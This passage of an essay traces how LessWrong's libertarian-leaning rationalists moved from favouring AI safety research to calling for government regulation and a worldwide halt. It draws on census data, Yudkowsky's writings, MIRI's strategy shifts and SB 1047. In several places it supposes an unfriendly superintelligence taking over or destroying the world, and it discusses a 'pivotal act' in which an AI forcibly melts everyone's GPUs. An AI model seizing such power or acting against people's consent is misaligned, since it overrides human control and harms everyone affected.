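or 8.2 points. If nothing had really changed, luck alone would produce a gap larger than this less than one time in twenty. The fall is just over the line, so one might conclude that LessWrong was moving away from libertarianism.

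But the samples weren't random, and the question had changed. In 2022 the organiser had let people write in their own label, and later called this "an unforced error". When he or she moved the write-ins to a separate question in the 2023 census, "liberal" came first, and the organiser suspected that the write-in option had been taking votes from the liberals. That option can't explain much of the change, because only ten people ended up under "Other" in 2022. If all ten had chosen "liberal", the liberals would have had 55 votes to the libertarians' 56, and the libertarian share would still have been 33.9%.

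A change in who answered is a better explanation. The 2022 census got 172 of its 186 responses in the first week, probably from people who follow the site closely. The next year the organiser advertised in more places, including two rationalist podcasts, and got three times as many responses. If 19 fewer libertarians had answered in 2022, their share would have been about the same as in 2023.

The sample's make-up kept changing after that. Under a third of the 2023 respondents said they had taken an earlier census, compared with just over half in 2024. The 2016 organisers looked for people who had moved from LessWrong to other blogs and forums. In 2011 Alexander could only establish that 519 of his 1,090 respondents had ever posted on the site.

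The larger censuses together are therefore a safer guide. Since 2014 the libertarian share has stayed between 25% and 29%, except in 2022, which had the fewest respondents of any year in the table after 2009. Over the same period the share of respondents who worked on or studied AI rose from about 3% to 15%. This increase doesn't seem to have made LessWrong much more or less libertarian.

A group's share can stay steady even when many people change their minds, if they do so in opposite directions. Some of the anarcho-capitalists and minarchists in the follow-up poll said they had once been liberals or conservatives, and one had come from the Green Party. The censuses don't follow the same people from year to year, so they can't be used to determine whether libertarians became more favorable to government as they became more worried about AI. The published responses are also anonymous, so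 nobody can look up how Yudkowsky or Mowshowitz answered, if they took part. Their signed writing is much better evidence of their politics.

### Blog readers, effective altruists and alignment researchers

Alexander's own blog, Slate Star Codex, ran a much larger survey, reported in *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017). Readers placed themselves at 4.55 on average on a ten-point scale where higher numbers are further right. If the scale ran from 1 to 10, the average reader was mildly left of the 5.5 midpoint. Readers were close to neutral on the minimum wage (2.9 out of 5) and strongly disliked Donald Trump (1.7).

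A left-right scale is a poor way to find libertarians. Someone who agrees with the left about immigration and with the right about taxes may well choose a number in the middle, alongside people with moderate views on both.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers nearly 6,000 people, more than twenty times as many as the 2024 LessWrong census. That size makes the blog's readers an attractive proxy for the rationalist community. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* uses them as one to compare rationalists with the American public, though it notes that the blog's readers may differ from LessWrong's. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 34% of people considered themselves members of the blog's community, another 34% answered "Sorta", and 32% said no. A survey of the blog's readers is therefore a reasonable guide to rationalists in general, but it will include many people who enjoy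 Alexander's essays and have no other connection to the movement.

Effective altruists are clearly less libertarian than LessWrong users. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70% of respondents leaned left, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. The libertarian share on LessWrong that year was nearly four times as high. The two surveys asked different questions, and some of LessWrong's libertarians might have called themselves centre-left on the EA Survey. But even if half of them had done so, about 14% of LessWrong respondents would still have been libertarian, roughly twice the EA figure.

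The gap exists even though the two groups share many members. In the 2023 census, 28% of LessWrong respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 35% said "Sorta".

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, surveyed a group of them in 2024 and found that, like the effective altruists, they leaned left.

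LessWrong has a lot of libertarians for an intellectual community. In the PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, only 13.4% accepted or leaned towards libertarianism, though the comparison is rough because the other options were egalitarianism and communitarianism. However, most rationalists aren't libertarians, and the phrase "libertarian except for AI" fits some of the movement's best-known writers better than it fits their readers.

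### Whether the libertarians are the ones worried about AI

Testing whether libertarians are especially keen to restrict AI would require comparing people's political labels with their answers to a question about AI policy. The census organisers have published comparisons of political labels with other answers. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four*, for instance, reports that left-libertarians gave 4.3% of their income to charity and libertarians 1.8%. The published results offer only indirect evidence about libertarians' views on AI policy.

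In 2009, when libertarians were the largest group, Alexander asked whether people preferred Yudkowsky's or Hanson's account of the singularity. Of the 114 who had an opinion, 85 sided with Yudkowsky. A good number of them were probably libertarians, even though Hanson's account gave markets a much bigger role.

In the 2011 census, 180 people chose unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than chose a bioengineered pandemic, while 352 people called themselves libertarians. So even if all 180 were libertarians, almost half of the libertarians did not put AI first. AI's share of the vote was still about one in six in 2014 and 2016. Someone who feared a pandemic most could also have been very worried about AI.

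The commenter who linked libertarianism to time on the site also found that people more involved in LessWrong were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest danger. This was still true when the commenter measured involvement only by karma and reading, leaving out time on the site. Libertarianism showed the opposite pattern. It seems people picked up the worry about AI by taking part and reading the Sequences, whereas the libertarians had mostly just arrived early.

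*2014 Survey Results* gives the most direct evidence. It lists correlations between people's answers, including how far they agreed with MIRI's mission. Agreement had a correlation of 0.107 with support for a basic income, so either answer accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other. The correlations with views on taxes and the minimum wage were too small to make the list, which goes down to about 0.1. Economic views therefore barely predicted support for MIRI, and its supporters were, if anything, very slightly to the left of other respondents. But in 2014 MIRI was doing mathematical research and wasn't asking for laws against building AI, so a libertarian could support its mission without making any exception.

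## The early view that research, not government, should handle the risk

LessWrong readers who endorsed MIRI's mission in 2014 were endorsing mathematical research, which MIRI had deliberately chosen over lobbying. From about 2000 to 2021, most people who worried about superintelligence thought the best hope was for researchers to work out how to build it safely. They expected governments to be of little use or to make things worse.

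### The case against regulation in 2001

In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his book-length proposal for designing a safe AI, Yudkowsky marks each option with a plus or a minus. He gives a minus to regulation and to relinquishment, which was Bill Joy's proposal to give the technology up, and a plus to "selective support", which means picking the technology you like and speeding it up.

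Yudkowsky's main complaint about regulation was that lawmakers wouldn't understand the problem. Almost everyone he had heard from wanted some unbreakable rule, like the laws that stop robots from harming people in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought that once an AI had stopped wanting to be friendly, its makers had already lost, whatever rules they had built in. He expected Congress to demand absolute rules anyway, because they are emotionally satisfying, and to treat features he considered essential, such as the AI's ability to modify itself, as loopholes.

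Enforcement would be hard even if Congress understood the theory. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He didn't believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and let a court check compliance.

He admitted that a review board could help if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But he expected the smartest researchers to be in front, and he thought the board would do more damage by forcing its ideas on them. His argument depended on who would be ahead, so someone who thinks, as he now does, that none of the leading companies has a workable plan should be more willing to let a board say no.

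He thought relinquishment was impossible. If "we" could all decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could end world hunger a lot more easily. Even if most countries banned AI, he argued, computing power would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". The ban would therefore put people who cared less about safety in the lead. He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to halt progress in computing to rid the planet of nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

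He also gave a numerical example of how fear can mislead people. Suppose one option carries a 20% risk of extinction, while another has a 5% chance of avoiding the danger entirely but otherwise carries a 90% risk. People who find any risk of extinction unacceptable may prefer the second option, although its total risk is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90).

The comparison depends heavily on the 20%. If going ahead instead carried a 99% risk, and a failed attempt at a ban left the risk at 99%, trying for the ban would lower it to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. That is still terrible, but better than going ahead. So someone who reasoned like this could switch from opposing a ban to supporting one without thinking any better of governments, just by concluding that safe AI was much harder to build than they had expected.

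### What "Politics is the Mind-Killer" advised

In February 2007 Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a short essay whose title became one of the rationalists' best-known slogans. He argues that people evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get them killed. As a result, they treat arguments as soldiers, and feel they must support all those on their own side and attack all those on the other. People who weigh evidence fairly as scientists, he writes, can turn into "slogan-chanting zombies" when a question divides the parties.

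His advice is more modest than the title. He tells writers not to take examples from current politics when making a point about science or reasoning, and to use Louis XVI if the point is itself about politics. He complains about a standard puzzle in AI research, which is to decide whether Richard Nixon is a pacifist, given that all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The puzzle is meant to illustrate reasoning with conflicting rules, and many other examples would have done that without making Republican students feel unwelcome.

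Yudkowsky says he isn't telling people to be apolitical. He calls politics an important domain and objects to it mainly as a place to learn or discuss rationality. The essay gives no reason not to write to a senator about AI.

But the slogan was easier to remember than the advice that came with it, and anyone who disliked a political discussion could cite it as a respectable reason to end the discussion. Posts that link to the essay give some idea of how people used it. By 2012 someone had written a reply called "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer". The site's guidelines for front-page posts linked to the essay in 2017, as did a moderator's notice about election discussion in 2020. In 2022 a reader asked whether there was any way to post about abortion policy "without getting super downvoted".

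The slogan also appealed to libertarians for a reason Yudkowsky hadn't given. *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com* reproduces part of a column by Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, who quoted the slogan in arguing that politics makes people worse. If politics does make people worse, libertarians have another reason to want less of it.

Still, the slogan can't explain everything. LessWrong readers went on arguing about political principles, and some of them took "politics" to mean only loyalty to a party. AI wasn't a party issue in 2007, so Yudkowsky's advice hardly applied to it. Avoiding politics probably did most of its harm indirectly. People who do so for fifteen years don't learn how a bill passes or whom to call about it, so political action looks even less promising to them.

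### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky made his fullest case for a research strategy in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place.

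He considered strategies that require everyone's cooperation impossible. Strategies that require a majority sometimes work, but they take decades and a good deal of luck, and he warned that history books mostly record the movements that succeeded. He wrote that a hundred million dollars is hard to raise, but "vastly easier" than a global political change.

However, which kind of strategy can work depends on what AI turns out to be like. Yudkowsky goes through the possibilities.

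If no single AI can do catastrophic damage, a majority of safe AIs can keep the others in check. He found some use for legislation in this case. A law could require researchers to report publicly how they plan to keep their AIs friendly, or punish them if their AIs cause damage. Some researchers would break the law, but civilisation would survive that, as it survives ordinary crime.

The first AI to reach some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, might instead gain so much power that it decides everything afterwards. In that case, someone has to get the first one right before anybody else builds one to a lower standard. This is extremely hard technically, but a single project could in principle do it, so a local strategy is enough.

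In the worst case, a single unsafe AI could destroy the world no matter how many safe ones existed. Survival would then require every developer to build only safe AI, and Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed in that case. Someone would eventually build an unsafe one, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

He thought a sudden jump in AI's intelligence was the most likely outcome, so he focused on making the first AI friendly. He also argued that this approach was safer. If AI improved slowly, the research would still be useful, and people could switch to making most AIs friendly. But a plan that relied on slow progress would fail completely if progress was fast.

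This is a good argument for doing the research, but a weaker one for staying out of politics in the meantime. By his own account, a political movement takes decades to build, so people who wait to find out whether AI is improving slowly will lose much of the time they need to build one.

The chapter also contains an argument that could support regulation. Yudkowsky counts anything that increases computing power as a net negative, because it lets less skilled people build AI without making safe AI any easier to build. He jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He now proposes restricting chips, but he didn't in 2008, because he thought that slowing a technology needs a majority to cooperate and halting one tends to need everybody.

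The Singularity Institute took the same position two years later. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) said that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. The paper gave this as a reason for concentrating on friendly AI, but it also listed international cooperation among the subjects worth studying.

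### The silent deaths of regulation

Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to distrust regulators in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). He wrote that the historical record shows too much caution, with "the many silent deaths of regulation being outweighed by a few visible deaths". If an agency takes five extra years to approve a good heart drug, the patients who die in those years look like ordinary victims of heart disease, and nobody blames the agency. If it approves a bad drug, reporters can find the victims and print their names. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore be too slow to approve drugs.

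Transhumanists could easily apply this argument to AI, since they expected a friendly superintelligence to cure most diseases, so any delay would mean more people dying while they waited. But the argument is about products that kill some of their users. If a mistake could kill everyone, including the people the technology was supposed to save, a delay of a few years may be well worth it. Yudkowsky already believed in 2008 that AI could kill everyone. His remark explains why he disliked regulators in general better than it explains why he didn't want them to control AI.

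### Careful developers, careless developers and publicity

Another common worry was that if the leading AI companies that took the danger seriously slowed down, less careful companies or China might overtake them. In "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (2022), Scott Alexander gave this as part of the reason people who feared AI got on so well with the companies building it. He compared their relationship to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties.

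Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets there first, and a careless rival has a 60% chance. If the careful company is 80% likely to win, the total risk is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28

or 28%. If it slows down alone, and its chance of winning drops to 40%, the risk rises to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 44%. But suppose a law slows both companies equally, and they use the time to halve their risks. The careful company is still 80% likely to win, and the total risk falls to 14%.

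This is a good argument against slowing down unilaterally, or against a law that only careful companies obey, but a poor one against a law that binds everyone. People who relied on it usually added that such a law was politically impossible, though most of them hadn't tried to get one passed.

Publicity also seemed dangerous. A government warned that superintelligence could destroy the world would also learn that it is possible and very powerful, and might decide to build it before its enemies did. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried about an arms race won by whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed.

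Something like this did happen, but governments didn't start it. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared what Google would do with AI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders had got an early investment from Thiel through contacts they made around the Institute's conference. The people who warned about AI had said fairly little in Washington, but they had been talking to the sort of people who might build it.

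### The pivotal act

Even if one careful group built a safe AI, someone else might build a dangerous one a year later. Yudkowsky's answer was for the group to use its AI for what he later called a "pivotal act", something that would permanently change the situation, above all by stopping anyone else from building an unsafe superintelligence. His usual example was an AI that builds tiny machines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. He said this was only meant to show how powerful the AI would have to be, and wasn't his actual plan.

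*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* contains a forerunner of the idea, Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario", in which a friendly superintelligence becomes "one underlying operating system for the Solar System". People could do nearly anything they liked with their own share of matter, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an error message. The Sysop is close to a libertarian's minimal state, except that nobody could vote it out or move away from it.

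Yudkowsky could distrust Congress and still accept this because his distrust was directed at human officials. In 2001 he argued that people abuse power because evolution gave them a tendency to, and that an AI needn't have that tendency. But in later versions of the idea, a small team would build a more limited AI and direct it to carry out the act. Humans would then control enormous power, and the old reasons for distrusting them would apply again.

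Critics objected that a pivotal act would be far more coercive than a law. A legislature debates a law in public, the people it affects get notice and can go to court, and a later legislature can repeal it. A team that melted the world's GPUs would destroy the property of millions of people without their consent, and most of them would never have endangered anyone. A libertarian who objects to a licensing office ought to object much more strongly to a pivotal act.

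A defender could reply that the act is justified because it defends other people's lives, which has some force if the danger really is that great. A defender could also say that the act happens once, whereas an agency lasts for decades and usually grows. It is doubtful that once would be enough, because chip factories would make more GPUs. The team would have to destroy those too, or watch the factories, and would end up doing much of what a government does.

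Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, made a more practical objection in 2022. If rivals know that an AI company plans to shut them down by force, they have good reason to fear it and to hurry. He thought it better to gather evidence of the danger and let the outside world, including governments, act on it.

### Dissent from inside the community

In December 2022 Katja Grace published an essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, on the website of AI Impacts, the research group she had co-founded. She wrote that people who fear a machine will take over the world can try to build another machine that takes over first, or they can try to stop people from building such machines. In her view, her community had thought a lot about the first option and surprisingly little about the second.

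She listed the reasons people had given her for this. They said that convincing AI professors of the danger was practically impossible, let alone convincing a sizable fraction of humanity. They also said faster progress might be safer, because it might be smoother or because safety work might be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives. And if nobody ever built powerful AI, they said, people would eventually die when the sun swallowed the Earth. This last reason argues only against stopping AI forever, which hardly anyone was proposing.

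Grace's main reply was that people often slow technologies down. Biologists paused some research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and opposition and regulation have held back human cloning, nuclear power and genetically modified food, all without unanimous agreement. Yudkowsky had been thinking about how to stop AI completely, which a single defector could prevent. Someone who only wants ten more years for safety research can gain some of that time through partial restrictions.

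Her case was also stronger by 2022 than it would have been in 2001. Yudkowsky had imagined a lone hacker building an AI in a basement, but the leading models of 2022 needed big datacentres and a great deal of money. Only a few companies could train them, and a government could easily identify those companies.

One commenter told Grace that she had misidentified the problem. The commenter thought that policymakers and most AI experts weren't convinced the danger was serious, and that if they had been, governments could have spent tens of billions on safety research. In the commenter's view, the first job was therefore to persuade them. This is a fair point, but it also supports talking to policymakers, which most of the community had avoided. Slowing AI became a much more common goal around the time of Grace's essay, and Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown three months later.

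After that, people started to ask why it had taken so long. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* came from a reader who had followed the subject from a distance for years, assuming that "top people were on it". One person who replied had foreseen a surge of public interest in 2022 and had cut back on technical work to prepare, partly because they had met anxious, well-connected people at a rich person's party. Others pointed out that the field had been tiny and that a few people had gone into policy. Jason Matheny, for example, became the founding director of a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University in January 2019.

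In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued that the community had made a forecasting mistake. Many stories about AI catastrophe assumed that society would notice the danger too late or do little about it. Barnett thought President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days earlier, was good evidence against this. He expected governments to regulate AI substantially whether or not the community asked them to, and he wanted effective altruists to work on making the rules sensible.

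A commenter called JWS blamed the assumption on the politics of the Bay Area rationalist scene, describing it as a "hive" of techno-optimistic libertarians who took it for granted that the government "doesn't know what it's doing and won't do anything". JWS also suggested that "Politics is the Mind-Killer" might be the rationalist idea that had aged worst, and later apologised for sounding harsh.

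Barnett shared the libertarian background but found this attitude puzzling. Libertarians complain that governments regulate every frightening new technology, often badly. If that is true, they should have expected a lot of AI regulation, as Barnett did. Their view gave them reason to expect bad regulation, but they needed some other argument to expect that governments would do nothing.

Barnett's own forecast has had mixed results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but governments have continued to pay attention to AI. They also took an interest in it well before anything like an extinction, a possibility the early stories often left out.

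### How much was ideology and how much was strategy

Most of the reasons for this view were strategic, and people without libertarian sympathies could accept them. Bostrom, for instance, had argued since 2002 for what he called differential technological development. *Differential technological development* describes this as trying to hold back dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. In practice, he and his readers also spent most of their effort on research, as did the effective altruists, few of whom are libertarians.

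The expectation of a sudden jump probably mattered most. If an AI might go from harmless to all-powerful in a week, Congress can't respond in time, even if it is competent and well-intentioned. This also answers Barnett's puzzle, since a libertarian could believe that governments overreact to every new technology and still think that AI would develop too fast for them to react. Yudkowsky's willingness to accept some legislation if AI developed differently is further evidence that he was reasoning about consequences.

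But ideology affected how much proof he asked for. In 2001 he wanted to see Congress master the theory of friendly AI before he would make any plans that relied on it. He asked for nothing comparable from his own Institute, which was a year old and proposed to solve one of the hardest problems in history with a handful of people. He said people who wanted to give up AI were satisfying a "will to meddle". After his practical objections to regulation, he added the ethical objection that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a way of running a society.

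A community of social democrats might have accepted the same arguments about sudden jumps and careless rivals. But it would probably also have sent a few people to Washington in 2005 as a precaution, and would have found out sooner whether officials could understand the problem.

The research plan had its own drawbacks. *What just happened?*, a recent retrospective, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable over the past decade, and helped the three leading companies to push ahead "under the banner of safety". Yudkowsky had worried much less about careful developers joining the race themselves than about regulators holding them back and leaving the field to careless ones.

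## How leading figures came to ask governments to act

In December 2020, more than two years before Yudkowsky publicly asked governments to step in, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan while continuing some research on a smaller scale.

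At first Yudkowsky didn't look to politics for a solution. In September 2021 he said that, at any realistic level of international cooperation, "we have a technical problem". Late that year he called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced, only nominally as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus quotes him as writing that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard".

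Some effective altruists thought policy could succeed where research had failed. Yudkowsky told them to start by getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He thought this would be far easier than stopping AI, so they would either gain useful experience or find out quickly how hard politics was. He had set much the same test in 2001, when he told people who wanted to halt computing to get rid of nuclear weapons first.

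### The pause letter and the Time essay

In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The Institute is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree to one quickly. Business Insider reported 1,125 early signatures, including those of Musk and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. The total later passed 30,000, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*

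Yudkowsky did not sign the call for a six-month pause, and explained why on 29 March in TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought the pause would be better than nothing. But it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. Governments would shut down the big GPU clusters and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. They would track every GPU sold and immediately sign agreements to keep the banned training from moving abroad. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it wasn't seeking an advantage.

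Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. He would have barred developers from training these on internet text, or to the point where they started talking or planning. He said he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the agreement even slightly. He didn't explain why he chose biology, but a transhumanist who hopes for cures would naturally want to keep that part of AI.

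His most controversial demand was that members of the agreement "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it was building a large GPU cluster, and that they fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. They should be willing to strike even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

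Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Two days later, Yudkowsky added a note saying that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to accept the risk that the other side might retaliate. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that striking a country outside one would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan, but he said a coalition could carry it out without Russia, whereas a plan that needed every country's consent would be impossible.

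In another note, he answered people, some of them professed libertarians, who said he was advocating violence. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, but that lawful and unlawful force differ in an important way. For example, he thinks rules that let residents block new housing are wrong, but he wouldn't endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them.

This is a good answer to anyone who accuses Yudkowsky of encouraging terrorism. It is less convincing to a rights-based libertarian, who doesn't think a legislature's approval makes force acceptable. It also doesn't justify the airstrike very well, since the country being bombed never agreed to the law it was breaking. To justify the strike, Yudkowsky has to argue that the coalition is defending itself, and the strength of that argument depends on how dangerous the datacentre is.

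### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they weren't ready for that, he wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. A government could support an off switch as a precaution, without believing that AI will kill everyone.

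Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff said they hoped for agreements to stop frontier AI development for "a very long time".

MIRI still wanted somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and would regard it as a tragedy if nobody ever did. But its staff doubted that regulators could tell when it was safe to continue. Soares therefore proposed that researchers work instead on enhancing human intelligence or copying human brains into computers, because officials could more easily judge whether those projects had succeeded. He was asking for an extremely strict law, but he tried to make it rely as little as possible on officials' judgement.

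In May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy with the objective "Shut it Down". Its communications manager feared that the usual bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise. She expected legislators to pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI would therefore state its full view bluntly and leave coalition-building to other groups. She wrote that many people at those groups privately agreed with MIRI. Her reasoning is consistent with public choice theory, because legislators who respond mainly to their own interests have a strong reason to stop something they believe would kill their families.

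Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the January announcement, writing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage beyond the short term. She wanted more technical work to support safety standards, and expected more from influencing AI companies' decision-makers than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

### What the 2025 book asked for

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made the demands more specific. They wanted all chips that could train advanced AI gathered where international monitors could watch them. They admitted that nobody knows how many chips would be safe to own without monitoring, and suggested a limit as low as eight of the best GPUs of 2024. They also wanted to make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI techniques.

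The ban on publishing goes further than Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in Time, which proposed lowering the cap on computing power as algorithms improved. A cap can only fall so far before it covers ordinary computers. Restricting research avoids that problem, but it also restricts what scientists may tell each other, which most libertarians would find harder to accept than a limit on hardware.

MIRI's other publications made similar arguments. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argued that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could still avert catastrophe. MIRI's David Abecassis described a draft international agreement that would limit the scale of training and restrict some research. Although people at MIRI want a halt, he also welcomed a much milder proposal in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as a foundation for governing AI in the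 US.

### SB 1047 and the lighter path

Alexander and Mowshowitz backed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to test the largest models but would not have stopped anyone from training one.

Alexander told the story of the bill on Astral Codex Ten after Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Someone had asked Alexander's ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to Scott Wiener, the state senator who later introduced the bill. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out what to say on the drive there. Alexander doesn't give her all the credit, since Wiener had also been going to discussions about AI in San Francisco.

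Two of the bill's three co-sponsors cared about AI risk: the Center for AI Safety, run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Encode Justice, a youth group. The third, a progressive nonprofit called Economic Security Project Action, wanted the state to build a computing cluster for academics and others who couldn't afford their own. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Musk and his company xAI supported it, and Anthropic eventually did too, after the bill was amended.

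Alexander used share prices to argue that the bill would have done little damage. The day before the veto, prediction markets put its chance of becoming law at 33%. If investors had expected it to hurt AI companies, the veto should have raised their shares by about a third of the expected loss. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the NASDAQ index. This is good evidence that investors didn't expect the bill to ruin these companies. But if they had expected it to cost the companies 1% of their value, the veto would have raised the shares by only about a third of a percent, too little to distinguish from a normal day's trading.

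After the veto of SB 1047, Ball warned the bill's supporters against forming an "unholy alliance" with unions and anti-disinformation campaigners. He saw the AI safety movement as pro-technology and sceptical of "massive state interventions in the economy", and offered to work with it on smaller pieces of the bill. Alexander replied that the bill had already been the compromise, and that even after its supporters watered it down, opponents said it would wreck California. He was willing to see whether socialists offered a better deal.

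MIRI could take the veto as proof that moderate proposals don't win over opponents. But if a governor would not sign a popular bill that mostly required testing, an international halt was presumably even harder to achieve.

### Explanations for the turn

The people involved most often cite the failure of technical research as their reason. Bourgon listed declining hope in a technical solution as one of two changes that had moved MIRI. In the discussion of his announcement, someone apparently answering for MIRI said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time. But Yudkowsky had lost faith in the research by the end of 2020 and was still mocking political solutions in 2022, so that loss of faith can't explain why he changed his position in 2023.

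Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive sooner explain some of the turn to governments. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6 years, with one person forecasting 52. But by Bourgon's account, they already expected it soon. An earlier arrival would also leave less time to negotiate a treaty, so expecting one isn't obviously a reason to choose politics.

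The public's reaction fits the timing best. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Yudkowsky reported in his essay that when friends told outsiders about the danger, the outsiders replied, "maybe we should not build AGI, then" (AGI is AI as generally capable as a person). He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. The essay was the most visited page on Time's site for a week. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

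There may have been a social change too. According to *robo's Shortform* (2024), people worried about AI had thought it "gauche" to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal, and were unprepared when the public proved fairly receptive. Bourgon wrote that public statements by the famous AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio seemed pivotal in getting people to take the risk of extinction more seriously. Their warnings probably also made it less embarrassing to ask for a law, though this is an inference.

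Effective altruists had also begun moving into policy work before 2023. They may well have made a bill like SB 1047 easier to write and defend, though this is again inference. Their work doesn't explain MIRI's position, since Bourgon's list of reasons doesn't include them and MIRI deliberately rejected the cautious style of the groups already working in policy.

None of these explanations requires anyone to have come to trust governments. Yudkowsky later told a reader who was tracing his change of mind that he was still no great optimist about policy: "There is just nothing else left." The failure of research seems to have mattered most to him, and the public's reaction persuaded him that asking governments to act was worthwhile. Alexander and Mowshowitz could support SB 1047 without losing hope in research, because testing the largest models is a sensible precaution even if alignment turns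 out to be fairly easy.

### What they asked for in late 2026

Public interest in extinction faded after 2023 as people got used to AI at work and school. It returned on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had helped train large models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic. Within a week, other employees quit or raised the alarm. Soares (2026) wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that many AI researchers now accepted a weaker version of his view, that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence. The attention also brought scrutiny of the rationalists. Duncan (2026) argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that their history, including what he calls "an affection for autocracy", matters now that people from the community want the public to trust them on AI.

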